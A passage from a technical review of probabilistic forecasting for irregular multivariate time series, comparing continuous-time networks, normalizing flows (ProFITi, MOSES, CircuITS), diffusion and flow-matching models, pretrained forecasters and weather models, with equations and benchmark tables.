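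| Data | Variables | Interval | Cells in 48 hours | Most values for one patient | Share filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet'12 | 37 | 1 hour | 1,776 | 520 | 29% |
| MIMIC-III | 96 | 30 minutes | 9,216 | 710 | 8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 102 | 1 minute | 293,760 | 1,340 | 0.5% |

The timing of a measurement can be informative. For example, a doctor may order extra potassium tests because a patient is getting worse. You, Zheng and Cartlidge (2026) warn in *Latent Laplace Diffusion for Irregular Multivariate Time Series* that forcing such data onto a grid can distort the timing and obscure what the gaps mean.

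DeepAR and TimeGrad update their hidden state once per step, so the state does not by itself reflect how much time has passed. A covariate for the elapsed time would help, but TimeGrad's noise network and the coupling layers of a flow also need a value for every series at every step. A fine time grid also makes sampling slow. With one-minute cells, a 12-hour forecast takes 720 sequential steps, or 72,000 network calls for TimeGrad with 100 denoising steps at each time step. CSDI can skip missing cells and takes time stamps as input, but still works on an array of fixed shape.

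### Hidden states that change between observations

One remedy is to let the hidden state evolve continuously. GRU-ODE-Bayes, from 2019, starts from a common recurrent layer called a gated recurrent unit (GRU). At each step, the GRU mixes its old state with a candidate for the new one, $\tilde{\mathbf u}_t$, in proportions set by a gate $\mathbf g_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathbf u_t=\mathbf g_t\odot\mathbf u_{t-1}+(1-\mathbf g_t)\odot\tilde{\mathbf u}_t.$$

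Subtracting $\mathbf u_{t-1}$ from both sides gives the change over one step. Letting the step shrink to zero turns that change into a differential equation:

$$\frac{d\mathbf u}{dt}=(1-\mathbf g)\odot(\tilde{\mathbf u}-\mathbf u).$$

The state follows this equation between observations and jumps when a new value arrives. For example, if the candidate stays at 0 and $1-g$ is 0.5 per hour, a state of 1 decays to 0.61 after one hour and 0.05 after six. An old reading therefore has less influence than a recent one, and the network can learn how fast that influence decays.

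Neural flows, from 2021, avoid the time spent solving the equation numerically by learning a function that gives the state at any later time directly. In this example, that function would be $e^{-0.5t}$. The "flow" here is the path of the hidden state, not a normalizing flow. In timings by Yalavarthi and colleagues, neural flows took between a fifth and about half as long as GRU-ODE-Bayes for one pass through the training data.

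To forecast, such a model moves the state to the requested time, and a small network converts it into a mean and a variance for each series. The training loss sums the Gaussian log-densities of only the observed series, so the model can train on data with missing values. But a joint forecast also needs a covariance for every pair of requested points, including pairs at different times, and the number of pairs varies with the request. A network with a fixed list of outputs can't supply these covariances, so these models usually give only separate Gaussian marginals.

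One could sample a value for 14:00, feed it back as if it were an observation, and then forecast 15:00, as DeepAR would. This makes the forecast values at the two times dependent. However, the resulting forecast for 15:00, averaged over the sampled values, could differ from the one the model gives when it forecasts 15:00 directly.

### Flows for series that are not observed together

Li, Leung and Wu (2023), in *Probabilistic Learning of Multivariate Time Series with Temporal Irregularity*, add a normalizing flow to these continuous-time networks. Their recurrent flow network (RFN) encodes the history in a hidden state with GRU-ODE-Bayes or a similar model. At each observation time, a continuous flow conditioned on this state turns Gaussian noise into the values of all $D$ series.

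If all the series are always observed together, the noise can have a full covariance matrix and the usual density formula applies. If only some are observed, the density of those series would require an integral over the others, as explained earlier. Li, Leung and Wu avoid the integral in two ways. They make the noise independent across series, so that the terms for the missing ones can be dropped. They also freeze the missing series inside the flow. With $s$ for flow time and $m_i=1$ if series $i$ is observed, each value moves according to

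$$\frac{dz_i}{ds}=m_i\,v_i(\mathbf z,s,\mathbf u).$$

This gives a valid density for the observed values, but it amounts to using a different flow for each pattern of gaps. During training, the flow transforms only the observed series and keeps the others at a placeholder of zero, whereas during sampling it transforms all of them. The density used in training is therefore not guaranteed to be a marginal of the distribution that the model samples from.

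The method also can't learn a relationship that never appears in the data. If two blood tests never share a time stamp, no term in the likelihood contains both values, so training provides no direct evidence about how they vary together at one moment. The network can only learn how past values of one test help to forecast the other. In their simulations, Li, Leung and Wu deleted half of each series independently, so any two series were observed together a quarter of the time. The model recovered correlation matrices close to the true ones, even though the true correlations grew over time.

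They paired the flow with four continuous-time or gap-aware recurrent networks and compared each pair with the same network with a Gaussian output instead. The table shows the results for GRU-ODE-Bayes on data with gaps.

| Data | CRPS: Gaussian | CRPS: flow | CRPS-sum: Gaussian | CRPS-sum: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hopping robot, 14 variables | 0.270 | 0.197 | 1.066 | 0.731 |
| US climate stations, 5 variables | 0.301 | 0.246 | 0.580 | 0.518 |
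| Biotechnology share prices, 8 stocks | 0.0163 | 0.0149 | 0.0578 | 0.0514 |

The flow improved both the CRPS and the CRPS-sum for all four networks on all three data sets. The CRPS fell by about as much as the CRPS-sum, so better marginals may account for most of the gain. On share prices, the choice of recurrent network mattered far more than the flow, since one network with a Gaussian output had a CRPS of 0.0068, less than half that of each of the other three with a flow.

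The RFN models the joint distribution of all the series at a single time, so it doesn't give a joint density for values at several future times. Li, Leung and Wu also caution that it has trouble learning dependence when more than about 85% of the values are missing, as they are in all three hospital data sets above.

### ProFITi: a joint density for any list of points

ProFITi (Yalavarthi et al., AAAI 2025) needs no grid for either the history or the forecast. The history is a list of observations, each with a time, a series and a value. The user supplies a second list of $n$ query points, each with a time and a series, such as (14:10, heart rate) and (15:00, potassium). The model returns a joint density for the values at these $n$ points. The query list can vary in length, and its order doesn't affect the result.

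First, an encoder called GraFITi turns each query point into a vector $\mathbf x_i$ that summarizes the relevant history. A normalizing flow then maps the $n$ values to independent Gaussian noise through a stack of identical blocks. Each block has three layers:

1. An attention layer mixes the values, $\mathbf z=\mathbf A\mathbf y$. It computes the weight $A_{ij}$ from the vectors $\mathbf x_i$ and $\mathbf x_j$, so the matrix grows or shrinks with the list.
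2. A second layer scales and shifts each value separately.
3. An activation function bends each value, since the first two layers alone could only produce Gaussian distributions.

Ordinary attention is unsuitable for the first layer because its matrix may not be invertible and its weights are always positive. ProFITi sorts the query points by time and then by series, sets all weights above the diagonal to zero, and forces the diagonal to be positive. These steps make the matrix triangular and invertible, and its determinant is quick to compute. The entries below the diagonal can be negative, so the layer can represent both positive and negative dependence.

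The activation must be invertible, cover the whole real line and never have a slope of zero. Most standard choices fail. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, isn't invertible, and the hyperbolic tangent only reaches values between −1 and 1, although Gaussian noise can take any value. Yalavarthi and colleagues therefore designed a new function, Shiesh:

$$\operatorname{Shiesh}(y)=\sinh^{-1}\!\big(e\,\sinh(y)\big).$$

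The Shiesh function has a slope of $e\approx2.72$ at zero, and its slope approaches 1 far from zero. An input of 0.5 becomes 1.15, while an input of 5 becomes almost exactly 6. By the change-of-variables formula, a single Shiesh layer multiplies the density at zero by 2.72, which turns a Gaussian into a distribution with a sharp central peak. The function and its inverse both have simple formulas, so the flow, unlike the RFN, doesn't need to solve a differential equation.

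### What the likelihood gain consists of

Yalavarthi and colleagues tested ProFITi on the three hospital data sets and on USHCN, daily climate records from about 1,100 US stations. The models read 36 hours of hospital data, or three years of climate data, and forecast the next three time steps. In PhysioNet'12, those steps contained 3 to 49 values per patient. The table shows the joint negative log-likelihood divided by the number of values, so lower is better. GraFITi+ uses the same encoder as ProFITi but outputs a separate Gaussian for each value.

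| Data | Gaussian process | GRU-ODE-Bayes | Neural flows | GraFITi+ | ProFITi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USHCN | 2.01 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.49 | −3.23 |
| PhysioNet'12 | 1.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.65 |
| MIMIC-III | 3.15 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.72 | −0.38 |
| MIMIC-IV | 2.79 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.29 | −1.78 |

ProFITi's log-likelihood per value is on average 2.0 nats higher than that of GraFITi+, the next best model, which means ProFITi gave a typical observed value about seven times as much density.

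Most of that gain came from the shapes of the marginals. A version of ProFITi without the attention layer, trained to forecast each value separately, beat GraFITi+ by an average of 1.4 in marginal log-likelihood per value. The ablation results on PhysioNet'12 are consistent with this.

| Version of ProFITi | Joint negative log-likelihood per value |
|---|---|
| Complete model | −0.65 |
| No attention layer | −0.47 |
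| No Shiesh activation | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.37 |
| Attention with positive weights only | −0.20 |
| Attention with a full square matrix | −0.78 |

Removing the attention layer, and with it the direct dependence between values, worsens the score by 0.18, while removing Shiesh worsens it by 0.93. Attention restricted to positive weights did worse than no attention. The full square matrix did best here, but computing its determinant takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, and it did much worse than the triangular version when the forecast was extended to 12 hours.

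The likelihood gain also exaggerates how much the forecasts improved. On USHCN, a score of −3.23 corresponds to a typical density of about 25, the density of a uniform forecast only 0.04 units wide. Yet the version trained on marginals improved the CRPS only from 0.222 to 0.192 on USHCN, and by about 1% on PhysioNet'12 and MIMIC-III. Climate records contain many identical values, such as zero snowfall, so the narrow spikes of density described earlier probably explain part of the USHCN result.

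### Forecasts that change with the question

Suppose a doctor asks ProFITi about point A, potassium at 15:00, and later asks about A together with point B, heart rate at 14:00. The second question contains no new information about the patient. Learning the *actual* heart rate at 14:00 could reasonably change the forecast for potassium, but merely asking about it should not. A model is marginalization consistent if integrating B out of the joint forecast always gives the forecast for A alone:

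$$\int p(y_A,y_B\mid\text{history})\,dy_B=p(y_A\mid\text{history}).$$

ProFITi doesn't have this property, and one attention layer is enough to show why. Measure both values from their expected levels, in units that make the diagonal weights 1. B comes first in time, so the layer computes

$$z_B=y_B,\qquad z_A=y_A-0.8\,y_B.$$

Solving for potassium gives $y_A=z_A+0.8\,z_B$, which has variance $1+0.64=1.64$ and a standard deviation of 1.28. If the doctor asks about potassium alone, the matrix has one entry, so $y_A=z_A$ and the standard deviation is 1. The chance that potassium is more than 2 units above its expected level is therefore 5.9% when the doctor asks about both A and B, but 2.3% when the doctor asks about potassium alone.

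The encoder might learn to compensate during training, but the architecture does not guarantee this. The encoder can also add inconsistencies, because the vector for one query point may depend on the other query points.

Yalavarthi, Scholz and colleagues confirmed the problem on two artificial two-variable distributions in *Marginalization Consistent Probabilistic Forecasting of Irregular Time Series* (2024). ProFITi captured the joint shape well, especially for one of the distributions, but gave the wrong marginal for the second variable, which the triangular layer computes from the first.

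Besides avoiding contradictions, consistency helps keep forecasts accurate for smaller sets of points. If a consistent model's joint forecast for 50 points is close to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, its forecast for any one of them is at least as close, because leaving variables out can't increase the divergence. An inconsistent model doesn't guarantee this, because it may use a different distribution when it forecasts fewer points.

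When a network takes the requested points as input, its forecast for one point can change with the other points requested. Grid models rarely have this problem because they usually simulate the same full path whichever points the user requests. TACTiS also accepts arbitrary time stamps, but its copula is valid only if training succeeds in making it so. Users can check any model that takes requested points as input by sampling a point alone, then as part of a longer list, and comparing the two sets of samples for that point.

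### Why Gaussian processes are consistent

A Gaussian process describes one or more series with a mean function and a covariance function. The mean function gives the expected value at any point, meaning a given series at a given time, and the covariance function gives the covariance between the values at any two points. Given the history, the forecast for $n$ points is a multivariate Gaussian. Each entry of its mean vector and covariance matrix comes from a formula that involves only the observations and the one or two points the entry describes.

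Removing a point from the forecast therefore deletes one row and the matching column of the covariance matrix and leaves every other entry unchanged. In the potassium example, a Gaussian process with the same joint distribution would have a variance of 1.64 for A, a variance of 1 for B and a covariance of 0.8 between them. In a forecast for A alone, the variance would still be 1.64. Irregular times need no special treatment, because the covariance function is defined for any pair of times.

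Gaussian process regression nevertheless had much worse joint scores than the neural models in the table above, apart from one interpolation network that failed on USHCN. The Gaussian assumption can't fully explain this, since GRU-ODE-Bayes and neural flows also assume Gaussian distributions and, unlike Gaussian process regression, ignore dependence. Yalavarthi and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian process had too few parameters. The method also becomes slow for long records because it has to invert a large, dense matrix.

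### MOSES: correlated noise and separate curves

The 2024 paper on consistency also introduces MOSES, short for marginalization consistent mixtures of separable flows. Where an ordinary flow creates dependence by transforming independent noise, MOSES starts from correlated noise and then transforms each value separately:

1. An encoder turns each query point into a vector, using the history but none of the other query points.
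2. These vectors give the means and covariances of a Gaussian over the $n$ points. The covariance matrix is the identity plus a low-rank part, so computing the density takes time proportional to $n$ when the list is long.
3. An increasing curve $\phi_k$, made of several pieces, converts each Gaussian value $z_k$ into a forecast value $y_k$. Its shape depends on the history and on point $k$ only.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 for several components, each with its own parameters, and mixes them with weights that depend only on the history.

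With one component, this is a Gaussian copula with flexible marginals, much like GP-Copula but for arbitrary points. The mixture allows more complicated dependence.

The proof of consistency follows the same construction. Since each curve involves one value, the Jacobian is diagonal, and the density of one component is

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\mathcal N\big(z_1,\dots,z_n;\,\boldsymbol\mu,\boldsymbol\Sigma\big)\prod_{k=1}^{n}\Big|\frac{dz_k}{dy_k}\Big|,\qquad z_k=\phi_k^{-1}(y_k).$$

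Integrating over $y_n$ removes the last point. The factor $|dz_n/dy_n|$ turns this into an integral over $z_n$, which deletes the last row and column of the Gaussian's covariance matrix. The other means, covariances and curves don't depend on point $n$, so the result is exactly what MOSES would output for the first $n-1$ points. The same holds for a mixture, because the integral of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the integrals.

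The last step works only if the weights stay the same when the list changes, so MOSES can't weight one component more heavily for the next hour and another for the next day, even where that would make sense.

### Joint scores against marginal scores

The table compares the two models after training on the joint likelihood. Both scores are negative log-likelihoods per value, and the marginal score is computed by querying the model for each value alone.

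| Data | Joint: ProFITi | Joint: MOSES | Marginal: ProFITi | Marginal: MOSES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USHCN | −3.23 | −3.36 | −3.32 | −3.36 |
| PhysioNet'12 | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.02 | −0.27 |
| MIMIC-III | −0.38 | −0.31 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| MIMIC-IV | −1.78 | −1.67 | 0.50 | −0.63 |

On the hospital data, ProFITi is slightly better than MOSES at joint forecasts but much worse at forecasting single values. The two models are about equal on USHCN. The contrast is much larger over longer horizons. For 12-hour forecasts on PhysioNet'12, ProFITi had a much better joint score than MOSES (−0.77 against −0.32) but a much worse marginal score (1.38, with a standard deviation of 1.76 across runs, against −0.08).

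Part of ProFITi's lead in joint forecasting comes from its encoder. When Yalavarthi and colleagues gave ProFITi the same encoder as MOSES, it kept its lead on PhysioNet'12 but fell behind on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The original ProFITi still did better on three of the four data sets under the energy score, which doesn't reward narrow spikes in the predicted density.

In MOSES, as in ProFITi, the marginal curves matter more than the dependence. On PhysioNet'12, removing the covariances worsened the joint score from −0.49 to −0.31, while removing the curves worsened it to 1.06. A single component, which is a Gaussian copula, did as well as the mixture on those data.

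### CircuITS and the end of the trade-off

MOSES has trouble when several series can each go one of two ways. If four vital signs each rise or fall independently, there are 16 combinations, and a mixture needs a component for each. Klötergens, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits for Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, found that MOSES failed to separate the branches in such a simulation even with 16 components.

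CircuITS starts with up to four candidate distributions for each series. Each candidate is a Gaussian copula with flexible marginals over that series' query points. One candidate might describe a rising series and another a falling one. The model then adds the series one at a time. With two candidates per series, it multiplies each of the two distributions for the earlier series by each of the two for the new one, then mixes the four products into two distributions. Two candidates per series were enough for the simulation on which MOSES failed.

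The mixing weights depend only on the history, so CircuITS is marginalization consistent for the same reason as MOSES. The table shows the joint negative log-likelihood per value when the models forecast the second half of each record from the first half. Human Activity contains readings from motion sensors.

| Data | Neural flows | ProFITi | MOSES | CircuITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USHCN | 1.44 | −1.51 | −1.55 | −3.59 |
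| PhysioNet'12 | 1.10 | −0.36 | −0.30 | −0.52 |
| MIMIC-III | 1.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| MIMIC-IV | 1.20 | 0.40 | −0.48 | −0.85 |
| Human Activity | 1.06 | 0.43 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

Across five data sets and four horizons, CircuITS had the best joint likelihood in 18 of 20 settings. ProFITi was best in the other two, both on PhysioNet'12. Consistency therefore does not require the loss of joint accuracy seen in MOSES.

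The lead is smaller on the energy score, where CircuITS was best in 10 of 20 settings and its average rank was 1.75, against 1.95 for MOSES. In some settings with short horizons, neural flows had the best energy score, even though they treat all values as independent Gaussians. Klötergens and colleagues point out that the likelihood rewards sharp density at the observed values, while the energy score penalizes occasional samples far from them. Removing the links between series worsened CircuITS's results by 0.23 to 0.31 per value on four data sets, so modeling the dependence helps. Replacing the flexible marginals with Gaussians worsened them by a similar amount on the three hospital data sets, 0.18 to 0.29, but by 2.47 on USHCN.

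CircuITS represents dependence between series with a few discrete combinations, so it can only approximate a smooth linear relationship between two series. Its results also depend somewhat on the order in which it adds the series. All three models come from the same research group in Hildesheim, which makes the comparisons consistent, but tests by other groups would strengthen them.

### Diffusion and flow matching at irregular times

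Diffusion models for irregular data are newer, and their developers have tested mostly single values. You and colleagues generate the whole horizon at once as a smooth curve in a compressed space. At each denoising step, their network, LLapDiff, predicts the parameters of a sum of fading waves:

$$\hat{\mathbf z}(t)=\sum_{j}e^{-\rho_jt}\big(\mathbf c_j\cos\omega_jt+\mathbf b_j\sin\omega_jt\big).$$

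The program can evaluate this formula at any set of times, and a decoder converts the results into values for the series. The decay rates $\rho_j$ are always positive, so the waves can't grow without limit. A typical learned rate is about 0.07, which halves a wave's height in about 10 time units.

LLapDiff doesn't move through the horizon step by step, so a 168-step forecast took 0.45 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for TimeGrad. Removing the inputs that describe the time gaps made its forecasts much less accurate, raising the CRPS on British weather data from 0.557 to 1.837.

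LLapDiff had the best average CRPS rank among nine models on seven data sets, but five of its eight rivals gave only point forecasts, which are at a disadvantage under the CRPS. TimeGrad was better on some air-quality and cryptocurrency forecasts. On US weather data, LLapDiff scored 0.440 at the longest horizon, worse than the 0.355 of a simple linear point forecaster.

The main results contain no joint score and no comparison with ProFITi or MOSES, so they don't show whether LLapDiff's sample paths have the right dependence. LLapDiff's design doesn't guarantee consistency either, because the network predicts the waves from the noisy values at all the requested times together.

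Researchers have only recently applied flow matching to irregular data. *Enhancing Irregular Time Series Forecasting with Continuous-Time Modeling Framework* (2026) notes that earlier flow-matching forecasters, such as TSFlow, mainly generate whole sequences and aren't designed for series observed at different times. Its model, WrapFlow, uses flow matching to correct an initial forecast at each requested point.

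## Comparisons with simpler, pretrained and weather forecasting models

Simpler models than flows and diffusion can also produce joint forecasts. Chen and Wang point out that a vector autoregression with Gaussian errors, once its parameters are fixed, gives a joint Gaussian distribution for the whole future path. In TimeGrad's own tests, such a model tied for first place on exchange rates. Its weakness is that it has $D^2L$ coefficients for $D$ series and $L$ lags, or 70,000 for 100 series and a week of daily lags. Diffusion doesn't solve this problem by itself because, as Chen and Wang note, being able to represent a distribution over many values doesn't make that distribution easier to estimate. Experiments are needed to show whether the added complexity is worthwhile.

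### Seventeen models under one protocol

Besher and colleagues compared 17 models on forecasts of airline passengers 12 months ahead, traffic at 963 sensors 24 hours ahead, and COVID-19 cases in 11 Belgian provinces 30 days ahead. They ran every model with its software library's default settings and drew 100 samples from each. The table shows the CRPS of some of the models. Engression trains a network to turn random noise into forecasts.

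| Model | Airline passengers | Traffic | COVID-19 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, bootstrap ensemble | 22.9 | 0.0088 | 67.2 |
| LSTM, quantile outputs | 56.5 | 0.0077 | 84.7 |
| DeepAR | 39.7 | 0.0157 | 48.3 |
| Transformer with masked autoregressive flow | – | 0.0250 | 55.3 |
| TimeGrad | – | 0.0090 | 54.6 |
| Engression | 31.9 | 0.0082 | 42.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5, pretrained | 15.5 | 0.0098 | 50.3 |
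| Chronos-2, pretrained | 28.9 | 0.0109 | 44.3 |

A different model did best on each data set, and Besher and colleagues conclude that no approach dominates. In these tests, the flow and TimeGrad were not accurate enough to justify the computation they needed. On traffic, an LSTM with quantile outputs came first of 13, TimeGrad fifth and the flow twelfth. On COVID-19 cases, the flow took 369 seconds to train and TimeGrad 233, while DeepAR took 32 and had a better CRPS than both. The 95% intervals from the flow and TimeGrad contained only 60% and 56% of the outcomes, respectively.

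These results are weak evidence against generative models in general. Each comes from one training run and one forecast period, and the models were not tuned, which may hurt a complicated model more than a simple one. The engression model for COVID-19 cases used the distances between provinces, which most of the competing models did not. A pretrained model may also have been trained on the airline series, since it is a textbook example. Most importantly, Besher and colleagues define the energy and variogram scores but report neither, so the reported scores do not reflect any dependence that the flow and TimeGrad learned.

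Run times also depend heavily on the software. Chronos-2 took 11 minutes on the 963 traffic sensors. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) report in *Chronos-2* that the model took 0.8 seconds for 100 series on a different graphics processor. At that rate, 963 series would take about 8 seconds.

### ProbTS: one step at a time or all at once

An older benchmark, *ProbTS*, explains some of this unevenness. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023) tested networks for long-range point forecasts alongside generative models for short-range probabilistic forecasts, two groups that researchers had usually tested separately. They trained each model five times and scored it by CRPS and normalized absolute error.

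Over short horizons the generative models did better than the models they were compared with, especially on data far from Gaussian, such as solar power. Over long horizons several of them did much worse, which is a poor result given that the CRPS puts point forecasts at a disadvantage.

Neither forecasting one step at a time nor generating the whole horizon at once was consistently better. Step-by-step models such as TimeGrad lost accuracy as the horizon grew and as trends became stronger, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. But they did well where seasonal patterns were strong, and TimeGrad beat the transformer PatchTST on traffic data. CSDI, a whole-horizon model, ran into memory limits on long horizons and forecast poorly even on small data sets.

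Data scaling explained part of the difference between stepwise and whole-horizon models. Reversible instance normalization subtracts each input window's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and undoes both steps on the forecast. It greatly improved the stepwise models over long horizons. When both used it, a recurrent network with a Real NVP flow beat PatchTST on hourly electricity transformer readings. But the normalization made forecasts worse on traffic data, which has little trend, and made CSDI worse on weather data. Comparing stepwise and whole-horizon models that scale their data differently therefore mixes the effect of scaling with the effect of the forecasting method.

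*Koopman Generative Operators for Efficient Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) uses the ProbTS scoring code for a narrower comparison, keeping the encoder that processes the history fixed and changing only the part that produces the distribution. In one of the 36 settings, forecasts of transformer readings 96 steps ahead, the paper's own method had a CRPS of 0.2150, a variational autoencoder 0.2205 and a Real NVP flow 0.2206. These differences are below 3% and each method was trained only once, so they are weak evidence that any one method is better. The similar scores suggest that the choice of generative method can matter less for marginal accuracy than the encoder.

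### What pretrained forecasters output

Pretrained forecasters are large networks trained on big collections of series that forecast new ones without further training. They have become hard to beat on marginal scores. Ansari and colleagues report that on fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Chronos-2's probabilistic skill score was 15 percentage points above that of the best model trained separately for each task. The skill score is the average percentage reduction in error compared with a forecast that repeats the last season. The models trained for each task included DeepAR and PatchTST but no flow or diffusion model.

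Classical methods were also less accurate in a smaller test, which measured only point accuracy. In *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (2026), Chronos-Bolt, an earlier model in the family, had a scaled absolute error of 1.187 over 36 series, compared with 1.337 for Theta, the best classical method.

The newest models read many series together but do not forecast them jointly. Chronos-2 alternates attention over time with attention across a group of related series, so one shop's recent sales can improve the forecast for another. *Chronos-2* (2025), the first report on the model, describes its output as an array with one number for each step, series and quantile level. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a model that also attends across series and outputs nine quantiles for each value. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) presents five models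 with 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, which led three benchmarks on release in June and also output only quantiles.

Sundial and PathFM, which Yao and colleagues at Amazon introduced in October 2026, both generate paths by flow matching. Sundial handles one series at a time, while PathFM generates the whole horizon for all the series together. The table shows a comparison by PathFM's developers. Marginal skill is the fev-bench score. Path skill covers 94 of the same tasks and combines six scores, including the energy score, the variogram score, and the CRPS of the total and maximum over the horizon. For models that give only quantiles, path skill uses the best of several methods of adding dependence over time.

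| Model | Output | Marginal skill | Path skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 9 quantiles for each value | 0.490 | 0.545 |
| PathFM, 300 million parameters | Joint paths for all series | 0.474 | 0.546 |
| Chronos-2 | 21 quantiles for each value | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| Toto 2.0, largest version | Quantiles for each value | 0.444 | 0.498 |
| Sundial | Paths for one series at a time | 0.334 | 0.401 |

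Models that output paths can still forecast them poorly. The older Toto 1.0 forecasts a block of steps, samples it and feeds the result back, and its path skill was only 0.246. It scored worse than repeating the last season on changes from one step to the next, probably because it draws the values within a block separately, which makes the paths too jagged.

To make PathFM sample faster, Yao and colleagues first trained an ordinary flow-matching model, then trained a copy to go from noise to forecast in one network call. In their design tests, path skill was 0.508 with ten calls and 0.522 for the one-call copy, so sampling in one call did not destroy the dependence over time. A smaller version of PathFM draws 32 paths for one history in about 52 milliseconds, while Chronos-2 takes 22 milliseconds to produce its quantiles.

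### Linking quantiles into paths

For 10 series and 24 steps, TimesFM-3 forecasts nine quantiles for each of the 240 values, or 2,160 numbers in total. None of these numbers describes how two values move together, and adding more quantiles wouldn't change that, so the user has to supply the dependence between values.

One method reorders samples to match past patterns, and weather forecasters call one version of it the Schaake shuffle. For example, if a forecast gives samples of 90, 100 and 110 for Monday and 80, 100 and 120 for Tuesday, the method takes three past weeks and puts each day's samples in the same order as that day's values in those weeks.

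| Past week | Monday's value | Tuesday's value | Ranks | New sample path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 61 | Lowest, middle | 90, 100 |
| B | 70 | 75 | Highest, highest | 110, 120 |
| C | 58 | 55 | Middle, lowest | 100, 80 |

Each day keeps the same three samples, so the marginals don't change. The same procedure works across series if the past values come from the same dates.

Another method estimates a single correlation between neighbouring steps from the history and uses it in a Gaussian copula. Suppose the correlation is 0.8. If the program draws 1.28 from a standard normal distribution for Monday, Monday's rank is 90% and the path takes Monday's 90% quantile. The draw for Tuesday then has mean 1.02 and standard deviation 0.6. If that draw equals its mean, the path takes Tuesday's 85% quantile. The user also has to decide what lies beyond the outermost quantiles. If the program repeats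 TimesFM-3's 10% and 90% quantiles there, a fifth of all draws will equal one of those two values.

Yao and colleagues tested such methods without retraining the forecasters. The table shows path skill, using the better of two treatments of the tails.

| Added dependence over time | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None, each step drawn separately | 0.475 | 0.492 |
| Same rank at every step | 0.460 | 0.474 |
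| Empirical blocks | 0.507 | 0.526 |
| Vine copula, built from pairs of steps | 0.521 | 0.536 |
| One correlation between neighbouring steps | 0.527 | 0.545 |

The simplest realistic model of dependence did best, perhaps because richer models have more to estimate from one history. Like CW-Gen, all methods based on past values in theory mistake predictable movement, such as a daily cycle, for dependence between forecast errors. However, a version based on residuals scored slightly lower than the one based on the raw history.

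### How much learned dependence adds

PathFM's lead over TimesFM-3 with one added correlation is 0.001, far too small to be statistically significant. Yao and colleagues designed both PathFM and the path benchmark, which might favour their model. But they also gave each quantile model the method of adding dependence that scored best on the benchmark itself.

A cleaner experiment holds the marginals fixed by keeping every value that PathFM sampled and changing only which values belong to the same path. Pairing the values at random raised the combined loss by 19%, while pairing them using a single correlation estimated from the history raised it by about 5%. The learned dependence therefore improves the forecasts, but the single correlation provides about three quarters of that improvement.

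Learning the correlation matters more when there is little history to estimate it from. With only 64 past steps, PathFM's path skill was 0.434, against 0.403 for TimesFM-3 with an added correlation. The differences across series were small. On 35 multivariate tasks, a variogram score for pairs of series at the same time was 0.1452 for TimesFM-3 with independent draws, 0.1415 for TimesFM-3 with correlations estimated from the history, and 0.1407 for PathFM, with the last two too close to rank.

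Sampling helps most in chaotic systems, where small errors grow until the forecast no longer follows the true path. Yao and colleagues continued 135 simulated systems for 4,096 steps and measured the distance between the values each model produced and the values the true system takes. The average distance was 9.69 for Chronos-2, which they had fine-tuned and which continued from its own point forecasts, 0.41 for the original Chronos, which samples its forecasts but uses no flow, and 0.25 for PathFM. Most of the gap between Chronos-2 and PathFM therefore seems to come from sampling rather than from the flow.

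Forecasting chaotic systems may not require a trained sampler. In *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026), a flow-matching model that needs no training had a lower CRPS on 135 chaotic systems than a fully trained standard one.

### GenCast and FGN: weather as a large-scale test

Global weather is a far larger joint forecasting problem than any of the standard benchmarks. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), one state of the atmosphere consists of about 87 million numbers, with 84 variables at each point of a quarter-degree grid.

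GenCast, an earlier model from Google DeepMind, uses TimeGrad's basic scheme at this scale. It takes the two most recent states and generates a complete state for 12 hours later by denoising, then feeds that state back in and repeats until the forecast covers 15 days. It was the first machine-learning model to clearly outperform the leading physics-based ensemble, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

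FGN (functional generative network) replaces the denoising with a single network call for each 6-hour step. At each step the program draws 32 Gaussian numbers, which set the scale and shift in normalization layers throughout the network. The same 32 numbers act on every location. Training runs the network twice for each example and minimizes the CRPS of the two results $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$, averaged over locations and variables:

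$$\tfrac12\big|x^{(1)}-y\big|+\tfrac12\big|x^{(2)}-y\big|-\tfrac12\big|x^{(1)}-x^{(2)}\big|.$$

Each term involves one location and one variable, so the loss never directly rewards correct dependence.

### Joint structure from a marginal score

The loss does not determine whether temperatures in different places rise and fall together. Suppose the network uses one random number $z$ to forecast temperatures of $20+2z$ and $18+az$ in two neighbouring towns. If the true standard deviation in the second town is 2, $a=2$ and $a=-2$ give equally good CRPS. The towns warm and cool together with $a=2$, but with $a=-2$ their average is always exactly 19, which would be absurd for neighbouring towns.

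The architecture makes the sensible answer much easier to learn because the network applies the same weights at both towns. Their surroundings are similar, so a given $z$ tends to push both temperatures the same way. To reach $a=-2$, the network would have to respond to $z$ in opposite ways at two nearly identical places. The loss determines the size of the variation, while the shared weights and shared noise favour variation that is coherent across the map.

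The small number of random inputs also helps. A network can't produce independent noise at a million grid points from 32 numbers. The equivalent in a linear model would be a covariance matrix with 32 shared factors and no independent part. Alet and colleagues suggest that under such constraints, the easiest way to get all the marginals right is to learn how they depend on one another. They stress that this is an intuition, not a guarantee, since separate models for each location could have a perfect CRPS and no spatial dependence.

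PathFM's last training stage also uses a marginal CRPS, along with a loss that keeps its paths close to those of the original flow. Adding the energy score to that stage did not measurably change its path skill.

### What FGN gained and what it cost

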